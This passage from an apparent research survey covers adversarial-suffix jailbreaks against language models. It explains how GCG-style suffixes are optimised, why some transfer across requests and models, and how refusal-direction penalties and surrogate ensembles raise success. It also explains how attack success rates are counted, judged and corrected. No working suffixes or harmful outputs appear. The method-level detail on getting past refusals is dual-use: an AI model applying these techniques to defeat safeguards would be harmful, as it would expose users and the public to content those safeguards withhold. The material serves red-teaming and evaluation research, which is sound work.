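Zou and colleagues searched on 25 requests at once to find a universal suffix, but searching on one request may be enough. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used GCG to find 50 suffixes, each for a single AdvBench request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama-2, a suffix worked on its own request 34% of the time, while the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

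The comparison favours the best suffix, because the researchers chose it by its results on the same requests. But even the average suffix did better across all the requests than suffixes did on the requests they were made for. A search that truly minimised the right loss could not produce this result. Huang and colleagues found that this was partly luck, since restarting a search with a new random seed considerably changed how universal the resulting suffix was. Some requests also consistently led to better suffixes than others.

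Pushing the loss lower can make a suffix work on fewer requests besides the one it was optimized for. In *AnchorRep*, suffixes whose final loss was at least 1.5 worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a lower loss. Ten steps of GCG on Mistral-7B were enough to produce suffixes that worked on 30% of other requests. The proposed explanation is that a long search overfits to details of one request that other requests don't share.

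To find out which suffixes carry over, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four models. They then looked for properties that predict success on a new request. Their main measure, the suffix push, is how far a suffix shifts the model's activations away from refusal, along the same refusal direction that Cakar and colleagues used:

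$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}} \cdot v - a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot v$$

Here *v* is the refusal direction and each *a* is the model's activation at the end of the instruction. If the request alone scores 5 along this direction and the request with the suffix scores 2, the push is 3.

Suffixes that pushed further away from the refusal direction succeeded more often, and requests that scored lower on that direction to begin with were easier to attack. Movement at right angles to it mattered less, and its effect varied between models. How similar in meaning a new request was to the one the suffix was found for explained at most 5% of the variation in success. An auditor therefore can't assume that a suffix found for one request about malware will work best on other requests about malware.

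### How universal suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for the mechanism inside the model. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each optimized for a single request, and paired every suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. They defined a suffix's universality as its success rate across all 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

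The suffix can influence the answer only through attention. In 1,000 successful prompts, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it to the template tokens just before the answer, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it to the answer's opening words.

The attacks might have failed because the model no longer began its answer with "Sure". To check, the researchers wrote an affirmative opening into the answer and blocked the connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than produce the opening words.

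They also tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained the same request in one prompt that had failed and one that had succeeded. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, and in most cases the failed prompt then produced a harmful answer.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from each part of the prompt:

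$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{Y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

*Y* is the total attention output in one layer, and *Y* with the subscript "suffix" is the part that comes from the suffix. The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. For example, if the total is (2, 0) and the suffix contributes (1.5, 1), the suffix scores 0.75.

GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request's contribution nearly disappeared in the later layers. The model's state just before it answers therefore depends mostly on the suffix and hardly at all on the request, which would normally make it refuse.

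In a sample of 350 suffixes, the correlation between this score and universality was a moderate 0.55 at the most informative layer, so other properties must matter too. The correlation remained when the researchers measured the score only on prompts that the model had refused, so the score doesn't simply record whether the attack worked.

Two interventions give stronger evidence than the correlation. One adds a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. This raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma-2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The search still used one request and took no more computation.

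The second intervention took the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their normal strength. On sets of 1,500 GCG prompts, this lowered the success rate from about 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points or less. But the suffixes in these prompts came from searches on the unmodified models, and a new search on a modified model might find others that work.

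This account concerns universality within a single model. It doesn't explain why a suffix that captures one model's attention should capture another's.

### What makes transfer more likely

A long search can also overfit to the model. Zou and colleagues tracked transfer to closed models during a search on Vicuna and Guanaco. Transfer improved over the first half of the 500 steps, as the loss fell steeply, then declined as the loss levelled off. A suffix may stop working even on the same model after further training. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that often worked on three original models never worked on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute.

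Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Llama-3.2-1B, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's did on Llama. An auditor choosing a surrogate model may therefore do better with a well-defended one, if the search succeeds on it.

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of transferring prompts to the target string. GCG forces the model to begin with particular words, even though it might naturally begin a compliant answer differently. A suffix that forces an unnatural opening has to exploit quirks of the source model. Yang and colleagues removed this requirement, which they call the response pattern constraint, by having the prompt itself ask for the desired opening, so the searched tokens only had to overcome the refusal.

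The second problem, the token tail constraint, comes from the end of the target string. Models differ in minor formatting choices, such as whether to put a heading in bold, and the ordinary loss penalises a harmful answer if its formatting differs from the target's. Computing the loss on only the first few target tokens removes this penalty.

Yang and colleagues searched on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 100-token prefixes, using 20 requests, and tested them on 200 HarmBench requests to seven other models. The table gives averages over three runs:

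| Model that received the prompt | Ordinary loss | Tail constraint removed | Pattern constraint removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 24.8% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 35.0% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 1.3% | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| Average of all seven | 18.4% | 14.1% | 44.8% | 50.3% |

Removing the pattern constraint accounted for most of the improvement. Removing the tail constraint helped only after the pattern constraint had been removed, and mainly on better-defended models such as Llama-2.

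The average was 50.3%, but results varied widely between weak and strong targets. On GPT-4, the full method had a success rate of only 13.5%, about the same as the 13.1% that Zou and colleagues got on an earlier GPT-4 with a plain instruction and no searched tokens. The requests and judges differed, so the match may be a coincidence. But the tests of the full method did not include the instruction alone, so some of the successes may owe little to the search.

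Huang and colleagues' method, IRIS, also changed the objective. They removed the refusal direction from Llama-3's activations and used the model's resulting output, which is natural for the model, as the target string. They also added a penalty for activity along the refusal direction, similar to the one Cakar and colleagues later used without any target. With both changes, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 2% to 58%.

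On 50 new requests, the best IRIS suffix from Llama-3 raised the success rate from 2% with plain GCG to 22% on GPT-4o, and from 20% to 86% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The headline figure of 76% for GPT-4o comes from a version that starts with a handwritten jailbreak and revises it with AutoDAN. AutoDAN without IRIS already reached 56%, so most of that success came from the handwritten material. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that penalising refusals improves transfer to closed models.

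### Searching across different vocabularies

Using several surrogates should help, because a suffix that works on all of them can't depend on the quirks of one. But GCG can easily add up gradients only for models that share a vocabulary. RAILS, a method that Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, introduced, avoids the problem by using no gradients. Each step works as follows:

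1. Make 1,024 random changes to the current suffix.
2. Convert each candidate to text, and let every surrogate model split that text with its own tokenizer.
3. Add up the models' losses, with more weight on models that the suffix doesn't yet overcome.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest total.

The loss includes a heavy penalty from the point where a model's greedy output departs from the target, so the search must get the first token right before it can benefit from later ones. RAILS also saves every candidate. At the end it picks 100, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search, and tests them on the surrogates. It then sends up to 20 of the successful ones to the closed model.

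With the best set of surrogate models for each target, RAILS succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo. No single set achieved all three results. Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together achieved the first two but only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised that to 22.0% but lowered the other two rates.

These rates are all consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would make the improvement on GPT-4 Turbo a difference of four requests. The benefit of using several surrogates is clearer on Gemini, where the best single surrogate reached 31.7%.

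Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2, the source model, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better, which again suggests overfitting. Much of RAILS's success comes from how it chooses among saved candidates. Without that step and its special loss, RAILS did about as well on Llama-2 (42%) as GCG (45%).

### Why the reported rates disagree

Four results for GPT-4 show how much the conditions vary:

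| Source | Version of GPT-4 | Prompts tried per request | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | March 2023 | Up to 4 | Reasonable attempt to comply, with human checks | 46.9% |
| Huang and colleagues (IRIS with GCG) | Not specified | 1 | Llama Guard 2 | 30% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Turbo, November 2023 | Up to 20 | HarmBench-style classifier | 22.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Turbo, November 2023 | 1 | HarmBench classifier | 13.5% |

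The last two studies attacked the same version, and their results are compatible. The study with the higher rate allowed up to 20 attempts. It also tested only 41 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 37%.

Trying more suffixes helps most when the target model is already vulnerable to attack. When Huang and colleagues tried all 50 plain GCG suffixes instead of only the best one, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o.

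The choice of requests can matter even more. Yang and colleagues' prefixes succeeded on 13.5% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4 but on 59.4% of requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Ordinary GCG reached 28.1% on AIR-Bench. Without the success rate for requests with no added text, it's unclear how many of the AIR-Bench requests the model would have answered anyway.

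Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to preference-optimised models, but they searched on one model at a time with GCG's ordinary loss, which later work identified as a poor objective for transfer. Even with a better objective, Yang and colleagues achieved a success rate of only 5.2% when they transferred prompts from Llama-2 to Llama-3. Transfer is now easy to reproduce on weakly defended models but remains unreliable on well-defended ones.

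### Newer closed models

Work from 2026 mostly fits that pattern. Xu and colleagues searched on Vicuna-7B with TAO-Attack and found a single suffix with a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and on Gemini 1.5 and 2 Flash. Jeong and colleagues also searched on Vicuna-7B, running SlotGCG for 500 steps, but they report effective transfer to models that include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

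Some researchers train a second model to generate suffixes, using suffixes that worked on open models as examples. *SALSA* (2026) reports that such a generator transfers to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Another generator's result on GPT-4o depended strongly on which open models had supplied its examples, so a single transfer rate may reflect the choice of open models as much as the target model.

Transfer success drops most clearly between two generations of OpenAI's models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.3% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. PAIR and TAP, which write prompts in ordinary sentences, also fell from above 40% to zero, so GPT-5 resists more than strange-looking suffixes. The paper's own attack still succeeded on 18.7% of requests to GPT-5.

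Prompt injection gives a similar result. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, GCG strings found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. There was little to transfer, because the search was only moderately successful on Qwen3-4B itself, at 24.1%.

Prompts that don't come from a token search can still carry over to more recent models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 simulated conversations that had worked best on the open model GPT-OSS-120B and replayed them unchanged on other models. Seven produced harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and six from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

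None of these studies tested the closed models released in the second half of 2026. Even if no suffixes transferred to those models, others might still work on them. For example, Huang and colleagues' improved suffixes from Llama-3 worked on only 8% of requests to Llama-2, but direct searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat have succeeded on nearly every request.

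## How success is counted

A success rate depends on several choices, including how many prompts researchers allow per request and which judge they use. Researchers reported different transfer rates for GPT-4 partly because they made these two choices differently.

### The formula and its choices

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the usual success rate in a way that is equivalent to this formula:

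$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le t \le K} J(q_i, y_{i,t})$$

Here *q*ᵢ is one of *n* requests, *y*ᵢ,ₜ is the model's answer on try *t*, and *K* is the number of tries allowed per request. The judge *J* gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The maximum is 1 if any try succeeds, so the formula counts requests, not answers. If three of ten requests each produce one harmful answer in 20 tries, the success rate is 30%, although only 1.5% of the answers are harmful.

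The researcher chooses the requests, the number of tries and the judge. The decoding rule and the search budget don't appear in the formula, but they affect which answers the judge receives. Some researchers also change the denominator, as Jones and colleagues did with their normalised rate for ARCA.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misleading comparison. A 2023 study compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and samples answers under many decoding settings. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the study reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But it chose from 392 answers per request for Generation Exploitation and used only one for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

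Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the decoding settings mattered by sampling 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised the chance of success from almost zero to a small one for some others, and 49 tries are often enough for such a request to succeed at least once.

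Changing the search budget can reverse which of two attacks scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception wraps the request in nested fiction, and the other method rewrites the request repeatedly. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers per request, DeepInception reached 66% and rewriting 16%. This limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

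*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same dataset and judge for every attack but keep each attack's original budget. Attacks that produce the same number of answers can also use different amounts of computation. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, GCG produced one final answer per request after 250 steps with 512 candidate suffixes each, or 128,000 in total.

### Rules for what counts as a success

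The simplest rule counts a run as a success if the model's output exactly matches the target string. Zou and colleagues used this rule for their harmful strings. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) still uses it to compare two versions of a search, and reports that one version matched the target opening in every run and the other in none.

When the target is only the opening of an answer, exact match can miss harmful answers that begin differently and count harmless answers that begin with the target. The best search by Li and colleagues matched the target on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 87% of cases, but the HarmBench judge rated the answer harmful in only 68%. By that measure, at least 19% of cases were false successes.

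String matching counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The list of phrases in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "unethical". An answer that gives full instructions for a crime but calls it illegal would therefore count as a failure.

The opposite error is more common. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the answers back. Its average success rate over three models was 96.0% by string matching, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% when a language model judged the answers, the lowest of the eight. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed were just the request translated back into English.

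GCG's results also varied with the rule:

| Model | Prompt | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | With GCG suffix | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | Unchanged request | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | With GCG suffix | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unchanged request | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With GCG suffix | 74% | 24% | 28% |

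Tan and colleagues found a similar gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where their attack's success rate was 93.3% by string matching and 62.6% according to GPT-4o.

The classifier in the table is a small model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Its developers, who also created Generation Exploitation, found that it flagged some answers containing only an end-of-text marker. It also gave DeepInception a success rate of zero on all three models, while the language-model judge gave it 37%. The classifier may have failed to recognise harmful content in a story, but without human labels we can't tell whether it or the judge was wrong.

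Other classifiers react to the subject of a conversation. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) decided against using a guard classifier to measure success because it flags answers that merely repeat the harmful intent of the request. On some of their data, the guard classifier's success rates differed from those of their language-model judge by up to 40 percentage points in either direction.

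A language-model judge receives the request, the answer and written instructions for deciding whether the answer complies. It can apply a more detailed definition of success, but it can also misclassify answers written in an unfamiliar style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for compliance. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

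### Graded scores

StrongREJECT gives partial credit. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the published formula as:

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Researchers may report the average score or the success rate, which is the share of answers scoring above 0.5. The two measures can differ widely. Ten answers that all score 0.5 have an average of 0.5 and a success rate of 0%, while five answers scoring 1 and five scoring 0 have the same average but a success rate of 50%.

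In practice, the graded scores may add little information beyond the success rate. GCG's average score on Llama-2-7B was 0.175 and its success rate was 18%, so nearly every answer must have scored close to 0 or 1.

The score measures how useful an answer looks. Specific, convincing instructions that would never work can still score 1. The grading prompt also includes an instruction to choose the higher rating when unsure, which makes false successes more likely. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as the judge instead of the original StrongREJECT model, so earlier checks of StrongREJECT's accuracy don't cover their results.

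A stricter definition of success can sharply lower the success rate. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each successful answer contained operationally useful details or only described the harmful activity in general terms. One of their attacks on a defended Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 67 of 100 requests but produced useful details for only 24.

### Requests the model would answer anyway

In the table above, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 34% according to the language-model judge, but Vicuna already answered 24% of the requests without a suffix. To account for this, Meade and colleagues subtracted the rate without the suffix, while Howe and colleagues attacked only requests that the chat model had refused.

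These methods can give different numbers for the same experiment. On Vicuna, 12 of the 50 requests succeeded without the suffix and 17 succeeded with it. Subtracting the two success rates gives an increase of 10 percentage points. If the 17 include all of the original 12, the suffix overcame 5 of the 38 refusals, or 13%. Subtraction can also hide changes in both directions, because a suffix may make some previously successful requests fail while making others succeed.

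If models answer many requests without any attack, the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier study, in which models answered between 31% and 52% of them without an attack. One supposedly harmful request was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

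Unchanged requests should also get as many tries as the attacks they are compared with. The earlier study gave each attack about 50 tries but the unchanged requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unchanged request from Llama-2-7B-Chat at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in the earlier study reached 88%, with a slightly different judge, and most of its other attacks stayed below 60%.

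Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all 50 unchanged requests when each was asked once. After 100 tries each, the success rate was 100% by string matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language-model judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, though some of the apparent successes were incoherent text.

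### How judges compare with people

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings on a fixed set of answers. HarmBench reported over 93% agreement for its judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested whether judges are as reliable on the answers that attacks produce.

The researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

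- Direct prompting, which sends the unchanged request repeatedly.
- GCG.
- GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR.
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the letters of the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored every answer, and people then labelled 6,642 of the answers it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The labels measured compliance, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves, and paid outside labellers who had passed a short test to label the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

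The automatic judge flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but human labelers agreed on only 1,437 of them, or about 22%.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%. On answers to direct prompting, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

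Changing the score at which an answer counts as harmful would not have fixed this. For GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one 64% of the time. For GCG-REINFORCE, the figure was 48%, slightly worse than chance.

The test was deliberately hard because the first judge had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and most of the remaining answers were likely to confuse a judge. The near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to all answers, but false alarms among flagged answers inflate the success rate. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it had passed as safe.

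The researchers give three reasons why a judge may do worse under attack. An adversarial prompt can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers in the judge's training data. Each model has its own writing style, and the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. The topic also matters, because propaganda can be subtler than explicit violence.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them agreed and were still wrong. Choosing the 41 requests that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but it also narrows the range of harms an evaluation covers.

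Some attacks benefit more than others from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N gives the judge thousands of opportunities to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, if every answer were harmless but the judge flagged 1% of them as harmful, it would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 independent tries. GCG-REINFORCE could also find suffixes that raise the judge's score without making the answer more harmful.

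The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

### Correcting for judge errors

If a study reports a success rate of 90% and the judge's precision is 0.6, the expected rate of real successes is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

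This calculation assumes that each success depends on one flagged answer. If the judge flagged three answers to the same request and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one was really harmful would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer is likely to wrongly flag similar ones.

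Multiplying by precision also leaves out the successes that the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for a single try that covers both kinds of error:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - a)$$

Here *a* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A comparison between two models can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, an attack has a true success rate of 50% on each model and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the second.

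Someone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the model measured at 60%, this gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. The judge's precision on that model is 0.75, so multiplying 60% by precision would give 45%. To use the full correction, researchers need human labels for some answers the judge marked safe, and separate error rates for each model and attack.

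Text in an answer can also manipulate the judge directly. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised judges' scores for deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation by altering those answers. They did not test judgements of harmfulness.

### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

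$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With a 4% chance per try, ten tries succeed about 34% of the time.

The effect of more tries can't be predicted from the average success rate alone, because it depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 4% chance on each try, the success rate after ten tries is about 34%. If 4 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 96 never do, the average is also 4%, but it stays at 4% however many tries are made.

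Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on Gemma-2-9B and found that the one that stopped more individual tries protected slightly fewer requests when attacks were repeated. SAGE has the model assess each request before answering it, while the other defence screens requests with a separate classifier. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and the classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries per request, however, the attacks had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier.

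The tries must also differ. In an early version of this experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed, which in effect gave them only one try. They recommend checking how many of the answers to each request are distinct.

### Predicting the rate for more tries

An attacker can automate thousands of tries, but running that many for every request in a test takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a method that predicts the success rate for a large number of tries from a smaller number.

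Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula above gives a request with no successes in 100 tries a zero chance of ever succeeding, even if its true chance is 1 in 500 per try. At that true chance, the request would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries about 86% of the time.

SABER instead assumes that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The method has three steps:

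1. Try each request *n* times and count the successes.
2. Find the values of α and β that make these counts most likely.
3. Use α and the success rate after *n* tries to predict the rate after *N* tries.

The last step uses this approximation:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

ASR@*N* means the success rate with *N* tries per request. Suppose the rate is 60% after 100 tries and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of tries tenfold multiplies the share of unsuccessful requests by 0.1⁰·⁴, or about 0.4, so that share falls from 40% to 16%. The predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is therefore 84%. With a larger α, the share of unsuccessful requests would fall faster.

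Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 tries per request to find the true success rates, then made predictions from 100 of those tries. When predicting the success rate at 1,000 tries, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. In one case on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious approach predicted 77.2%.

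The best attack also depended on the number of tries. With one try on GPT-4.1-mini, suffixes from ADV-LLM, a trained generator, worked better than random changes to the request's letters. Random changes were ahead by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations. It fits badly when many requests almost always succeed and many almost never do. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed, which is wrong if a filter always blocks some of them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that treats a share of requests as unbreakable. None of their three attacks was a gradient-based search. SABER's predictions are based on the judge's verdicts, so the method can't correct a judge's false alarms.

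The same formula gives a measure called Budget@τ, the number of tries per request needed to reach a chosen success rate τ:

$$N_\tau \approx n \left( \frac{1 - \text{ASR@}n}{1 - \tau} \right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the example above, reaching 90% would take 100 × 4²·⁵, or 3,200 tries. The result is sensitive to α, and would be 1,600 if α were 0.5 instead of 0.4. In three tests with a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to predict budgets of 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Budget@τ shows how many tries an attacker needs, which a success rate for a single try doesn't.

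### Sampling error

Many of the studies in this field use 40 to 100 requests, so chance has a large effect on their results. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of requests and *z* is 1.96. For 32 successes in 40 requests, the observed rate is 80% and the interval runs from about 65% to 90%. For no successes in 50 requests, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%. For no successes in 100 requests, Zhang and colleagues' slightly different method gives an upper limit of 3.6% for the true rate.

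On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 17 of 50 requests, which gives an interval of about 22% to 48%. Without a suffix, 12 of the 50 succeeded, which gives an interval of about 14% to 37%. The intervals overlap considerably, so these totals alone are weak evidence that the suffix helped. Since both tests used the same requests, comparing the outcomes request by request would be more informative, but that requires the individual results.

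The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test requests. It doesn't include errors by the judge or differences between runs of the search. The differences between runs were large when Li and colleagues repeated their searches for a shared suffix.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate the same quantity, and the measurements must be accurate enough to support the conclusion. To let readers check this, a report should state:

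- **Requests:** which ones the researchers used, why answering them would be harmful, and whether they excluded any that the model answered without an attack.
- **Model:** the exact version, system prompt and decoding settings.
- **Search:** the access to the model, the number of steps and candidates, the total computation and the rule for stopping.
- **Tries:** how many answers or prompts each request could use, how the researchers chose among them, and the success rate of the unchanged request with the same number of tries.
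- **Judge:** the definition of success, the judge's version and instructions, any score threshold, and the judge's error rates against human labels for each model and attack.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of requests, an interval for the rate, and the variation between complete runs.

Nguyen and colleagues add that the final result should, where possible, come from a judge that did not guide the attack. They also recommend keeping every answer and the result for each request, so that other researchers can apply a new judge to the old answers, or recalculate the rate for fewer tries, without repeating the search.

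## What a success rate says about a deployed system

Even a carefully counted attack success rate measures one search on one model. The researchers usually had the model's weights, sent their prompts straight to it and could try as often as they liked. Attackers on a deployed system may have none of these advantages, but they may have more time and a wider choice of methods.

### From a successful search to harm

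Suppose an attacker searches for a suffix on an open model and sends it to a closed chatbot. The attack does harm only if the search finds a working suffix (*S*), the suffix transfers to the chatbot (*T*), the prompt and answer get past any filters (*F*), and the answer is useful to the attacker (*U*). The chance of all four is:

$$P(S) \times P(T \mid S) \times P(F \mid S, T) \times P(U \mid S, T, F)$$

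Multiplying invented values of 80%, 20%, 10% and 50% gives 0.8%, a hundredth of the 80% laboratory rate. Each factor applies only to attempts that got through the earlier steps, so multiplying rates from separate studies can give the wrong answer. For example, the suffixes that transfer best might also be the easiest for a filter to catch.

Most laboratory searches use the target model's own gradients. An outsider can't do this with a closed model, so the laboratory success rate is higher than the same search would achieve there. Having to transfer token sequences found on another model lowers the rate further, and can lower it to zero for well-defended models.

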